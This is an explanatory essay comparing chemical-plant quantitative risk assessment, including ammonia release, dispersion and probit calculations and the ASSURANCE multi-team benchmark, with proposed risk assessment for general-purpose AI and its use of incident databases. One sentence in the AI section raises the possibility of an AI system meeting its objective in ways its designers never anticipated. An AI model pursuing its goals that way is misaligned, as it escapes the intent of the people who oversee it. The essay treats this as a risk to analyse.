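# Quantitative risk assessment for AI without physics-based hazard models

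## How the risk of a chemical plant is calculated, and which inputs AI lacks

Quantitative risk assessment (QRA) is the calculation of how often harmful events will happen at an installation and how bad they will be. After a series of explosions and toxic clouds at large plants, chemical engineers borrowed the method in the mid-1970s from the nuclear industry, which calls it probabilistic risk assessment. Pasman and Fabiano recall in *Trends, problems and outlook in risk assessments* that it started endless arguments. Some engineers saw it as a panacea, while many doubted that human error could be quantified. The method still spread, largely because land near industrial harbours is scarce. Dutch authorities, for example, use it to decide how close to a plant people may build houses and whether to license the plant.

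Some researchers now want to do the same for general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as large language models that can do many kinds of task. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the method for these systems. The chemical calculation, however, relies on records of how often equipment fails and on hazard models, which use physics to estimate the harm that a release of material or energy causes at a given distance. AI has nothing comparable to either. Working through the calculation for a real kind of plant makes it easier to see where the gap is.

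### Listing the failures and finding their frequency

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes an ammonia store that feeds a fertiliser factory. The store is real, but its owners insisted on anonymity and the team altered the surroundings and the weather. One refrigerated tank holds 15,000 tonnes of liquid ammonia at −33 °C. Ten smaller tanks hold up to 100 tonnes each at outdoor temperature, under enough pressure to keep the ammonia liquid. The surrounding area includes a densely populated town, a village, a stadium that fills for a few hours a week, and a resort that is crowded in summer.

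The analysts begin by listing what can go wrong. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the plant's piping diagram section by section and asks what would happen in each if there were no flow, too much pressure, or flow in the wrong direction. Pasman and Fabiano call the work tiring and warn that it can miss the overall picture. Some analysts therefore work backward, starting with an event such as an ammonia escape and asking what could cause it.

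Working backwards in this way produces a fault tree. For example, overfilling might burst a tank only if the level gauge sticks and both the automatic cut-off and the relief valve fail. If the gauge sticks once in ten years, the cut-off fails one time in a hundred and the valve fails one time in a thousand, the tank bursts 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001 times a year, or once in a million years. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. In general, the probability of A and B equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, a rule that *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) treats as essential to the whole method. If one careless crew maintains both safety devices, the valve might fail one time in ten when the cut-off has failed. The tank would then burst once in ten thousand years, a hundred times as often.

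For many leaks, the analyst uses a count of past leaks instead of the tree. Dividing the number of leaks in vessels of some type by the number of years those vessels were in service gives a base rate, which is how often an event happens per unit of exposure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's regulator of workplace and plant safety, maintains a standard set of these rates in *Failure Rate and Event Data for use within Risk Assessments* (2017). Analysts usually assume that failures occur at a constant rate λ, so the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − exp(−λT). A tank with a failure rate of 5 in a million per year, the figure used from here on for illustration, has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of failing during thirty years of service.

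The analyst works forwards from the leak with an event tree, which forks wherever events could go differently, such as whether the operator closes a valve, which way the wind blows, or whether anyone is outdoors. The probabilities at each fork add up to one, and the frequency of any end point is the frequency of the leak multiplied by the probabilities along the path to it. Engineers call the full drawing a bow tie because of its shape, with the fault tree on the left, the leak in the middle and the event tree on the right.

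### From the hole to the house

If one of the pressurised tanks develops a hole 50 mm across, below the liquid level, the simplest formula for the release rate is Q = K A √(2ρΔP). Here A is the area of the hole, ρ is the density of the liquid, ΔP is the pressure difference between the inside and outside of the tank, and K is a factor of about 0.6 that accounts for the narrowing of the jet. For ammonia at 20 °C, this gives roughly 36 kg per second, which would empty a full tank in about 45 minutes.

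Wind carries the gas off and turbulence spreads it. The Gaussian plume is the simplest model of this. It rests on the assumption that, averaged over some minutes, the concentration falls away from the centre of the plume along a bell curve, both sideways and upwards. At ground level, directly downwind of the release, the concentration is

C = Q / (π u σy σz) × exp(−H² / 2σz²)

Here C is the concentration in kilograms per cubic metre, Q the release rate in kilograms per second, and u the wind speed in metres per second. The widths of the two bell curves are σy (sideways) and σz (vertical), in metres; both grow with distance from the source, and faster in turbulent weather. H is the height of the release. The part before the exponential divides the gas released per second by the volume of air it mixes into per second, so doubling the wind speed halves the concentration. The exponential lowers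 the concentration for gas released above the ground and equals one for a leak at ground level.

For a house 450 m away, in a wind of 5 m/s on an overcast day in open country, standard curves give σy ≈ 35 m and σz ≈ 21 m. So C ≈ 36 / (3.14 × 5 × 35 × 21) ≈ 0.0031 kg per cubic metre, or about 4,400 parts per million (ppm) by volume.

This formula is wrong for the ammonia in that tank. Ammonia gas is lighter than air at the same temperature, but when the pressurised liquid escapes, it boils violently, cools and throws out fine droplets, forming a mixture heavier than air. Chlorine, already a heavy gas, behaves the same way. Hanna and Chang, in *Chlorine and Anhydrous Ammonia Concentrations Observed and Simulated*, describe a dense cloud of gas and droplets at ground level. *Jack Rabbit II* (2016), a presentation on a series of American field trials with chlorine, reports that such a cloud at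 first mixes poorly with the air, lingers near the release in light winds and collects in low ground. Analysts therefore use heavy-gas models, which follow the cloud as it spreads under its own weight and draws in air, until it is dilute enough to drift like an ordinary plume. HSE uses one called DRIFT. The rest of the example treats 4,400 ppm as if such a model had produced it.

The next step is to estimate what fraction of the people exposed to a given concentration would die. Toxicologists combine concentration C and exposure time t into a toxic load, Cⁿt, where the exponent n depends on the gas. In HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity*, methyl isocyanate has n = 1, so 150 ppm for 5 minutes does the same harm as 25 ppm for 30 minutes. Ammonia has n = 2, so doubling the concentration does as much harm as quadrupling the exposure time. HSE estimates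 that an ammonia load of 3.78 × 10⁸ ppm²·min kills about 1% of the people exposed, and that 1.03 × 10⁹ ppm²·min kills half.

A probit function joins such points into a curve. Hansler, Gooijer and Wolting (2013), in *Acute Inhalation Toxicity in Quantitative Risk Assessment*, give the form that Dutch rules use:

Pr = a + b ln(Cⁿt)

The constants a, b and n depend on the substance. Pr, the probit, is a position on a bell curve. A value of 4 means that 16% of the exposed people die, 5 means 50% and 6 means 84%. Fitting a line through HSE's two ammonia loads gives b ≈ 2.32 and a ≈ −43.15. Someone who stands outside the house for 30 minutes receives a load of 4,400² × 30 ≈ 5.8 × 10⁸, which gives Pr ≈ 3.67 and a probability of death of about 9%, rounded here to 10%.

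The curve is steep. The same half hour of exposure kills about 97% of people at 8,800 ppm and far fewer than 1% at 2,200 ppm. A twofold error in the concentration can therefore greatly change the estimated chance of death at a particular house. The effect on a map is milder, because the distance to the line inside which at least one person in ten would die changes by a factor of about 1.5.

The data behind the curve come mostly from animals and are poor. HSE explains that observing a 1% death rate directly would take a group of at least 100 animals, while routine tests use 5 or 10 rats or mice. When it has too few data points, HSE estimates the concentration that causes a low death rate by dividing the concentration that kills half of the animals by four. The Dutch functions assume that nobody shelters, gets medical treatment or leaves. By January 2013, a Dutch expert panel had reviewed 46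 substances. It approved functions for 36 and rejected 6, mainly because good data were lacking.

### Individual risk and group risk

The individual risk at a place is the probability per year that an unprotected person who stayed there permanently would die from an accident at the plant. For each scenario the analyst multiplies the frequency by the probability that the wind blows that way and by the probability of death, and then adds up the scenarios. If the wind blows towards the house 20% of the time, the tank contributes

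5 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 × 10⁻⁷ per year,

or one in 10 million a year. The other nine tanks, the pipeline, the trucks and the ships add their own contributions. Lines through places of equal risk make a contour map around the plant, which planners can hold against whatever limit the law sets.

Individual risk does not depend on how many people live nearby, so analysts also calculate group risk. Suppose the house belongs to a village of 100 people, all about 450 m from the tank. A stadium stands at the same distance in another direction, and the wind blows towards it 10% of the time. The stadium holds 3,000 people for five hours a week, or 3% of the time. A tank failure kills about 10 people if the wind is blowing towards the village and about 300 if it is blowing towards a full stadium. The frequency-fatality curve (F–N curve) plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people,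 for every N. Here F is about one in a million a year for 10 or more deaths and 1.5 in 100 million a year for 300 or more. A person who never left the stadium would have half the villager's individual risk, but the curve shows that the stadium is the more dangerous place to build beside a tank.

### Why the physical models matter

The analyst can do this calculation even if no tank at this store has ever leaked. The release formula works for a hole of any size and the dispersion model for any wind, so the analyst can calculate the consequences of accidents that have never happened, even at a plant that has not been built. A record of past leaks would not show the effect of a larger tank or a new housing estate.

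The models can also be checked against outdoor releases. In 2015 and 2016, the Jack Rabbit II trials released chlorine nine times over a flat desert in Utah, between 5 and 20 tons each time. *Results of comparisons of the predictions of 17 dense gas dispersion models* (Mazzola, Hanna and colleagues, 2021) compares the measured peak concentrations, at distances from 200 m to 11 km, with predictions that scientists in seven countries made from the same inputs. As a group, the models came within about a factor of two of the measurements. At any one distance, though, the highest prediction was about thirty times the lowest, and only five or six models did consistently better than the rest. In *Jack Rabbit II Chlorine Release Experiments*, HSE's scientists judged the DRIFT model reliable for releases of this size. The desert was an easier test than many other sites would be, because chlorine reacts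 with plants and soil. Earlier Jack Rabbit trials suggested that moist soil rich in organic matter could remove up to half of a two-ton release within 20 m.

Physical models also put an upper bound on the harm, which may matter more than the other two advantages. A tank holding 100 tonnes cannot release more than 100 tonnes. Mixed into air at the concentration that reached the house, that amount fills about 32 million cubic metres, a layer ten metres deep over some three square kilometres. The limit holds whatever the cause, including sabotage and causes nobody thought of. A planner who puts the worst hole and the worst weather into a tested model can calculate a distance beyond which a release will kill nobody, without knowing how often the tank fails.

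### Three kinds of uncertainty

Some of the uncertainty in a QRA comes from chance, such as which year the tank will leak or where the wind will blow that day. Analysts call this aleatory uncertainty, and the calculation is meant to describe it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. Paté-Cornell illustrates the difference with a die: the next throw of a fair die is uncertain even though the odds are known, but if the die might be loaded, the odds are uncertain too.

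The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the NRC, divides lack of knowledge into three kinds in its guidance NUREG-1855.

Parameter uncertainty is doubt about the input numbers, such as the 5 in a million. Serious failures are rare, so there is little data for estimating their rates. Analysts therefore represent a failure rate as a probability distribution and carry that distribution through the calculation.

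Model uncertainty is doubt about which form of model to use when several are available and none is clearly more correct than the others. HSE once used a dispersion model from the late 1970s called DENZ. When HSE compared it with DRIFT on a selection of chlorine, sulphur dioxide and ammonia releases, DRIFT predicted that the area of dangerous dose would reach less far. Changing the software therefore changes the boundary mapped around the same tank.

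Completeness uncertainty is doubt about whether the analysis includes all the ways to fail. For example, in the earlier Jack Rabbit trials, in 2010, some of the released chlorine erupted violently as it changed from liquid to vapour. *Jack Rabbit II* lists these eruptions as a previously unknown hazard, so no assessment before then could have included them. When analysts knowingly leave something out, the NRC has them add it or show by a pessimistic calculation that it would make little difference. The NRC says no analysis can deal with failures that nobody has thought of, and for these it relies on several layers of protection, generous safety margins and monitoring of the plant in operation.

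Lauridsen and colleagues found these categories too simple and added "operational" uncertainty, which comes from analysts' choices of databases, models and boundaries. The addition was justified, since the seven teams that assessed the ammonia store got widely differing results.

### The same inputs for an AI system

Suppose somebody uses an AI system to help make a pathogen and then releases it. The chain of events is the person's decision to try, the system's help, the making of the pathogen, its release, the spread of the disease, and the deaths.

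For some attacks, a consequence model can estimate the harm at the end of the chain. In the simplest epidemic model, the fraction z of a population that eventually catches the disease satisfies z = 1 − exp(−R₀z), where R₀ is the number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. An R₀ of 2 gives about 80%. For conventional explosives, blast follows a scaling law in which eight times the explosive doubles the distance at which a given pressure occurs. Both models apply whether or not the attacker had help from AI. The epidemic model is less reliable, because the R₀ of a pathogen that has never circulated is partly a guess, and because people stay at home when others fall ill. For harm through network attacks or mass persuasion, there is no physical law to start from.

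AI lacks a frequency for the initiating event. Tanks of one type stay much the same for decades, so analysts can count leaks per vessel-year. For an AI system, even the unit is unclear. It could be a conversation, a user or an hour of operation, and in cases of misuse the event is somebody's decision. The analyst also cannot build the frequency up from parts, as a fault tree does for the tank. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that neural networks, unlike most hardware, cannot be divided into components with their own failure rates, and that developers keep changing them through further training and new releases. A rate measured on last year's system may not apply to this year's. The NRC had encountered a mild form of this problem in ordinary software, and it gives digital instrumentation and control as its example of equipment whose failure modes nobody fully understands.

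Human behaviour is harder to account for. In the chemical calculation it enters mostly at the end, and the analyst can handle it with a pessimistic assumption, as the Dutch functions do by assuming that everyone stays outdoors. An AI risk calculation has to account for attackers, who, unlike the wind, look for ways around safeguards. An attacker who gets past one safeguard is more likely than average to get past the next, so the probabilities along the event tree cannot simply be multiplied as though the safeguards were independent. Wisakanto and colleagues extend this concern to the AI system itself, which might find ways of meeting its objective that its designers never anticipated. The analyst also has no obvious pessimistic assumption to use, short of supposing that every attack happens and succeeds.

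The last input AI lacks is a complete list of the ways the system can fail. A HAZOP team can overlook hazards, but it can work through the whole piping diagram. A general-purpose AI system has no such diagram. Wisakanto and colleagues propose searching by aspects of the system: what it can do, what it knows about, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor then traces pathways from each aspect to harm and places likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example an order of magnitude wide, rather than assigning exact probabilities. This should catch more than a list of the usual worries would, and broad bands reflect the precision available. Where there is no frequency data, the assessor must still choose the band by judgement, and nobody can show that the search is complete.

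Paté-Cornell's account gives some grounds for going on anyway, because in her view a probability need not rest on statistics, and often cannot. An analyst may draw on operating records, data from similar equipment elsewhere, tests, engineering or social-science models, and expert opinion. The first nuclear power stations had no operating history, so their analysts used the record of the reactors in US Navy submarines. AI has some version of most of these sources: incident reports, earlier systems, evaluations and many experts. But the submarine record could be carried over because the reactors obey the same physics as a power station. Analysts have no comparable theory for judging how far the record of one AI system applies to the next. Without one, they also have no equivalent of the 100 tonnes in the tank to limit the harm when the frequency is wrong.

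## How far expert teams agree when they assess the same plant

The ammonia store in the previous section comes from ASSURANCE, a European experiment that ran from May 1998 to April 2001. Seven teams assessed the store separately. They came from HSE, the consultancy Det Norske Veritas, the University of Bologna, and research institutes in France, Greece, the Netherlands and Finland. Two public research centres, Risø National Laboratory in Denmark and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in Ispra, Italy, compared the results. These results show how QRA performs in practice, which is a fairer standard for AI methods than QRA as textbooks describe it.

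In a first attempt between 1989 and 1991, the Joint Research Centre had given eleven teams a similar task. Hourtolou (2002), writing for the French team in *ASSURANCE*, recalls that the results varied widely and that nobody could work out which factors were responsible. The coordinators therefore split the new exercise into stages and compared the results after each one.

All the teams had the same documents and one visit to the plant, and answers to any team's questions were shared with everyone. Each team first listed the possible accidents by its own method, such as a HAZOP, a fault tree or a checklist. The lists differed in detail, but every team found the most important accidents. The teams agreed less on the words they used for likelihood. According to Hourtolou, one team used "probable" for frequencies between one in 100,000 and one in 10 million a year, which another team called very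 improbable.

The teams then agreed on eleven accidents that everyone would assess: breaks in five pipes, failures of the two arms that unload ships and trucks, and ruptures of four kinds of tank. Six teams calculated how often each accident would happen. The French team, from the institute INERIS, used a deterministic approach, which counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident, from one to more than three, and gave no frequencies.

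### Frequencies

For the failure of the truck-unloading arm, the lowest estimate was 1.5 in 10 million per year and the highest was 3.7 in 1,000, about 25,000 times as high. The estimates varied partly because the teams pictured the plant differently. One team counted 10 m of the main feed pipe and another 1,000 m. For the pipe between the ship terminal and the refrigerated tank, one team assumed 20 hours of use a year, while others treated it as always in use. Teams also chose different failure databases, or took different numbers from the same one. Only some allowed for external impacts. The team that counted only 10 m of feed pipe still got the highest frequency for it, because its allowance for external impacts outweighed everything else.

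The coordinators then fixed the pipe length, hours of use, number of unloadings and number of tanks in service, and the teams recalculated. The table gives the highest estimate divided by the lowest, calculated from the frequencies that Lauridsen and colleagues list.

| Accident | First estimates | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Feed pipe (8-inch) | 42 | 26 |
| Pipe to the users (4-inch) | 12 | 19 |
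| Pipe between ship terminal and refrigerated tank (10-inch) | 20,000 | 6 |
| Outlet pipe of the refrigerated tank (20-inch) | 100 | 15 |
| Outlet pipe of a pressurised tank (4-inch) | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship-unloading arm | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck-unloading arm | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Ship's tank | 250 | 250 |
| Refrigerated tank | 100 | 50 |
| Pressurised tank | 26 | 33 |
| Truck's tank | 150 | 3,100 |

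Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining spread between the teams' estimates as a factor of 10 to 100, except for the truck arm. In their own figures, however, the spread also exceeds a factor of 100 for the ship's arm, the ship's tank and the truck's tank. The teams ended further apart on the truck's tank than they began, because one of them raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The estimates for the truck arm stayed so far apart because of one team. It had split the accident into four causes: the arm breaks, the truck moves off too early, a flange is defective, or somebody connects a flange badly. Databases had a failure rate only for the first cause, so the team had to guess the other three. Including them made the analysis more complete, but the guesses dominated the total. Without this team, the estimates differ by a factor of 40. Its high estimate is not necessarily wrong,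 since a truck can drive off with the arm attached.

Hourtolou observes that the widest gaps were for ships and trucks, often because of a single outlier, and that results for fixed equipment were closer. The group also tried to separate the effect of the analysts' judgement from that of their models, but could not because each kind of model needed different inputs. Some required only the diameter and length of a pipe, while others also needed the cause of the leak or the number of valves.

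### Distances

The teams agreed most closely on the simplest physics. They used the release formula given earlier to calculate how fast ammonia would escape from the broken outlet pipe of the refrigerated tank, and got between 1,100 and 2,500 kg per second. The coordinators attributed the difference to the factor K. The teams' estimates of the total amount released varied more, from 47 to 750 tonnes, partly because they made different assumptions about how long it would take somebody to close the valves.

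The teams differed most over the rupture of a ship's tank, which would spill cold ammonia onto the river. Some of it would dissolve and some would evaporate, and estimates of the evaporated share ranged from 8% to 60%. For a light wind and stable air, estimates of the distance at which the gas would kill about 1% of people in half an hour ranged from 65 m to 10 km.

The teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank differently. Some assumed that the tank vanished and all its contents were exposed to the air at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed but the concrete wall around it held, so gas escaped only through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof gave way. The distances ranged from 250 m to nearly 5 km.

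Lauridsen and colleagues rated the importance of each source of uncertainty with stars. Only the definition of the accident got five. The choice between a light, neutral or heavy gas model got four, and differences between dispersion programs got three. Specifying exactly what breaks and how would therefore have improved agreement more than replacing the software.

### What a planner would have decided

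French planning rules at the time were based only on consequences. A planner would have drawn the zone of lethal effects around one of the pressurised tanks at 570 m using one team's result and at 3,800 m using another's. The Dutch rules for new plants used the contour where individual risk was one in a million a year. Among the five teams whose contours the coordinators could compare, the average radius of this contour ranged from 820 m to 1,676 m. For the contour at one in 100,000, the Dutch limit for existing plants, it ranged from 125 m to 1,310 m. The coordinators concluded that the choice of analyst could change a planning decision more than the choice between the French and Dutch approaches.

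A twofold disagreement about distance amounts to a larger disagreement about risk. If the contours are treated as circles, a house 925 m from the plant lies on one team's one-in-a-million line and well inside another team's one-in-100,000 line, so the two teams' estimates of the risk to its occupants differ more than tenfold.

The group risk estimates varied more. At a frequency of one in 100,000 a year, the teams' F–N curves gave accidents affecting between 20 and 2,000 people, or between 20 and 200 without the most pessimistic team. The Dutch limit at that frequency was 10 people, so every team that calculated group risk rejected the plant. However, the coordinators had made rejection likely by inventing a dense population close to the plant.

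### Where the teams agreed

The six teams that calculated frequencies agreed much more on how to rank the accidents by likelihood than on the frequencies themselves. In the first round, all six ranked the rupture of a truck's tank as least likely, and four ranked the ship-unloading arm as most likely. With common assumptions, all six put the ship-unloading arm first, even though their frequencies for it ranged from 1.3 in 100,000 to 8 in 1,000 a year. Two teams now put the refrigerated tank last instead of the truck's tank.

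The French team's count of barriers gave nearly the reverse order. It placed the failure of the ship's arm among the least likely accidents, because more than three independent things had to go wrong, and the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that a count of barriers leaves out how good each barrier is. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten stop fewer accidents than one that fails once in 10,000. Estimating frequencies was therefore useful even where nobody should have trusted the absolute values, because the teams had to consider how often each safeguard fails. The teams' consistent ranking could still be wrong, because they drew on overlapping data sources and may share errors.

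### Whether the results are random

In *Quantifying Risk and How It All Goes Wrong*, Miller (2018) gives the harshest reading of these results, calling the QRA process "random within two to four orders of magnitude". Miller, a British safety consultant, stopped using QRA after ten years. He also distrusts the leak records behind the failure rates and would replace QRA with a written argument.

Several details of his account are wrong. He mentions six consultancies, but there were seven teams, including a regulator and a university, and six of the teams calculated frequencies. He counts three accidents whose first estimates varied by more than four orders of magnitude, but there were two, and a third came close. He attributes the differences that remained after the recalculation to "analysts guessing", a phrase that Lauridsen and colleagues apply only to the truck arm. He also compares the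 frequencies for that arm with British limits on risk and finds that they range from intolerable to broadly acceptable. Those limits apply to a person's chance of being killed, whereas the frequencies are for a leak, so the comparison shows how wide the spread is but not which side of a limit the plant falls on.

Miller is close to right about the size of the spread, though. The first estimates differed by one to more than four orders of magnitude, and more wide gaps remained after the recalculation than he reports.

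It is harder to defend calling the errors random. One team gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents in the first round and for seven in the second, and it also drew the largest risk contours. If the errors were random, the highest estimates would have come from different teams. A habit of caution that raises most of a team's estimates would explain why the teams agreed on the order of accidents but not on their frequencies. If so, a regulator who always hires the same analysts may get consistent decisions without learning the true risk.

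### What would repair the method

Rae, Alexander and McDermid reached a similar verdict on accuracy before Miller, without giving up QRA. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (2014), they argue that a method cannot be accurate if different people who apply it to the same plant get very different answers. They cite the European benchmark exercises, in which differences of more than three orders of magnitude were common and some reached six. They reject the claim that QRA measures real-world risk well enough to base decisions on the total.

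How accurate an estimate must be depends on how far it is from the limit. Rae and colleagues cite an American study of nuclear reactors, where the target for one kind of risk was 5 in a million a year and the estimate for two reactors was 5 in 10 million. The estimate must be accurate to within a factor of ten to show that the reactors meet the target, and few of the ASSURANCE frequencies would meet that standard.

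The York researchers still think that QRA, done well, probably helps engineers design safer systems, because building the model can reveal weak points even when the total is wrong. They add that nobody has tested whether it does this better than cheaper qualitative methods, which share many of its flaws. They propose a maturity model, a checklist of flaws arranged in levels. At the lowest level, the written record is too thin for a reviewer to reconstruct what the analysts did. At the next, the errors outweigh the uncertainty the analysts meant to measure, for instance because they left out human error or worked backwards from the target. An assessment reaches a level only when it is free of all the flaws below it. The researchers call the scheme a hypothesis that still needs testing.

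Pasman and Rogers, in *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment results?*, also written before Miller's paper, concede that independent analysts can differ by orders of magnitude. They recommend the maturity model, tests of the physical models against experiments, independent review, and a strict separation between the analyst and the decision-maker. They also recommend combining scarce data with records from similar equipment by Bayes' theorem, which updates an earlier estimate with new evidence. In their example, a standby pump has failed 2 times in 10 starts. That record alone gives a 90% range for the failure probability of 0.04 to 0.51. Adding the record of similar pumps, which failed 15 times in 100, narrows the range to 0.10 to 0.21.

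The calculation works only if the other pumps are similar, which is a matter of judgement. It would have helped to estimate the failure rates of the ammonia tanks, but pooling data cannot determine what counts as a "catastrophic rupture".

Pasman and Rogers complain that analysts still seldom report a range around their results. A range would help, though probably less than readers might expect. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an older benchmark exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread between the teams' results. A reader with only one assessment could not have told how far another team's might differ.

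ARAMIS, the European project that followed ASSURANCE, tried to bring the assessment methods closer together. *Convergence in risk assessment for SEVESO sites* presents it as a major step towards common practice, and explains that European law sets clear aims for managing these risks but does not define which accidents to assess. Common practice would remove differences like those over the refrigerated tank, but it would not show that the agreed answer is correct, because teams can agree by sharing the same mistaken assumption.

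### Finding the source of a disagreement

The teams still had to use judgement, but with the physical models the coordinators could trace disagreements to particular judgements. Every team calculated a release rate, a released amount and a distance, so the coordinators could see at which step the results diverged. Each disagreement then required different work to resolve. Experiments could establish how much ammonia evaporates from water, and a sentence in the instructions could define the rupture of the refrigerated tank. The disagreement about the truck arm required records of drivers who drove off too early.

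If two assessors give probabilities a thousandfold apart for an AI-assisted attack, and neither has written down any intermediate quantities, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the system, the attacker or the meaning of "attack". A hundredfold spread alone would not make an AI method worse than the ammonia calculations. Wisakanto and colleagues propose bands for AI that are one order of magnitude wide, which is narrower than the gaps between most of the ammonia frequencies, even though engineers have used the ammonia equipment for decades. The AI method would be worse if the assessors could not say which step caused the spread or what evidence would reduce it.

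## Whether records of AI incidents can supply base rates

Several organisations now list harms caused by AI systems, and some publish yearly totals. An analyst who needs a starting frequency for an AI risk calculation would naturally turn to these records. Engineers have kept similar records for decades, and their experience shows that a base rate requires much more than a list of accidents.

### How a count becomes a rate

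If n events happen during an exposure T, the estimated rate is

λ = n / T

Three ruptures in 1,000 vessel-years (for example, 100 tanks over ten years) give a rate of 0.003 per vessel-year, but chance strongly affects an estimate based on so few events. If ruptures occur independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the analyst can calculate a 95% confidence interval for the true rate. The lower end is the rate at which three or more ruptures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which three or fewer would. The expected numbers of ruptures at these two ends are 0.62 and 8.8, so the interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.009 per vessel-year, a factor of 14. Thirty ruptures in 10,000 vessel-years give the same rate with a much narrower interval, 0.0020 to 0.0043.

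The range accounts only for chance variation. It depends on the assumptions that somebody noticed every rupture, that 1,000 is the right number of vessel-years, and that the tanks on record resemble the tank under assessment. Much of the work of building a failure database goes into making these assumptions reasonable.

Oil companies have pooled their reliability records since the early 1980s through OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data). They agree on a boundary for each kind of equipment, such as which parts belong to a pump, then record how many units they own, how long the units have been in service and what form each failure took. The OREDA handbook lists the number of failures beside the time in service, and its ranges account for both chance and differences between installations.

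Britain also has the Hydrocarbon Release Database, which records the oil and gas leaks that offshore operators report to the safety regulator. HSE's *Offshore accident and failure frequency data sources* recommends it for work on British installations. The review also asks every data source to report the underlying population along with the number of failures.

For plants on land, HSE uses its own table of failure rates, which gives 2 sudden ruptures per million vessel-years for pressure vessels that hold liquefied petroleum gas (LPG). In 1983 a trade association surveyed British LPG tanks and found no catastrophic failures in 280,000 vessel-years of service. A record with no failures can still set an upper bound, and HSE inferred a rate below 2.5 per million. Extending the record to 1992, on the assumption that no tank had failed in the meantime, lowered the figure to 0.94 per million. HSE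 still kept 2, partly because 95% of the tanks held less than a tonne and larger ones may fail at a different rate, and partly because 2 per million is its standard value for other pressure vessels. Half of that value is an allowance for external hazards such as floods, vehicles and aircraft.

So the entry is partly a count and partly a judgement, and other entries in the table rely less on counts. HSE used fault trees to calculate the rates for small unpressurised tanks, and expert judgement to estimate the benefit of a second wall around a refrigerated tank. The 5 in a million used earlier for the ammonia tank is HSE's rate for a 50 mm hole in a pressure vessel, which comes from studies of chlorine vessels at water treatment works in the 1980s. Alongside the LPG entry, HSE lists estimates of the sudden rupture rate from other sources, and the highest is about 3,500 times the lowest.

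### What is wrong with the engineers' records

Miller, who gave up QRA, blames much of its inaccuracy on the leak data. Most recorded leaks are small and come from worn valve seals, pitted pipes or badly tightened flanges. The large leaks behind well-known disasters had other causes, such as brittle fracture, excess pressure or a mistake in reconnecting equipment. Because the databases contain few large leaks, and none at all in some categories, analysts fit a curve to leaks of every size and use its upper end to estimate the frequency of large ones. Miller likens this to predicting cancer rates from data on the common cold. His criticism does not apply to the LPG entry, which comes from a survey of catastrophic failures themselves, but nearly all the tanks in that survey were small, which is a similar weakness.

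The size of the population is often a guess too. Operators fill in a form only after a leak, so the forms can show what share of leaks involved a flange. To estimate how often a flange leaks, an analyst must multiply that share by the number of leaks and divide by the number of flanges in service, which nobody reports. Miller cites a 2013 review which found that one set of population estimates had not been updated for ten years.

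Industry-wide averages also hide causes that exist only at some sites. If brittle fracture can happen at only 1% of installations, a rate averaged over all of them understates the danger at that 1% by a factor of a hundred. The categories used to sort incidents can mislead too. At Piper Alpha, the North Sea platform that burned in 1988, gas escaped where workers had removed a relief valve for maintenance and left a loose cover on the flange. A database that sorts leaks by equipment classes this as a flange leak, although the flange did not fail and the causes lay in the work permits and the shift handover.

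The choice of database can therefore determine the result. *Essence of accuracy and acceptability of failure rate data in risk assessment*, by Nair, compares five sources of gasket failure rates, which range from 2.6 in 100 a year to 5 in a million a year. Nair also draws the group-risk curve for one offshore installation using two sets of data. Most of the curve stays below the limit when it is based on offshore release records, but with HSE's rates for plants on land it exceeds the limit for accidents killing up to five people. Nair considers the offshore records the better match, which is surely right, but an analyst without them could not have noticed the difference.

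Companies also do not always share their data. HSE's *Update of pipeline failure rates for land use planning assessments* describes an attempt to replace failure rates that were over ten years old. Two industry groups supplied or published usable data, but a third, the European gas pipeline operators, did not make its records available.

### Who records AI incidents

Most published counts of AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and human editors decide whether it describes an incident. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), the editors accept any event in which somebody alleges that an AI system helped to harm people, property or the environment, or nearly did. They counted Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as an incident,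 though nobody was hurt. They list dangers that have not yet led to an event separately, as "issues". The editors group all reports of one event into one incident, and by 2024 they had sorted more than 3,000 reports into some 750 incidents. They have proposed calling a repeated failure a "variant" if it has the same causes, involves the same systems and does similar harm as an existing incident.

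The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that uses software to collect events from news in many languages instead of relying on submissions. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the Stanford institute's yearly AI Index, gives the monitor's total for January 2026 as 435, its highest month, and its six-month average as 326. The AI Incident Database has 362 incidents for all of 2025. An average month in the OECD's monitor therefore has nearly as many events as a year in the database, because the two projects count different things.

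MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model sorts the roughly 1,600 records by type of risk and rates their severity. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) reports that at first one request to the model summarised the reports and classified the risk. A second rated the harm from the structured summary alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. The scale measures severity within each kind of harm, such as financial loss or physical injury, so the same score for two different kinds does not necessarily mean equal severity.

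In spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. A later page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*, reports that the tool agrees with an expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but this work is still unpublished. If that holds up, the tool reads the reports about as well as a person does, though it cannot supply facts that a news story left out.

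### A rising total

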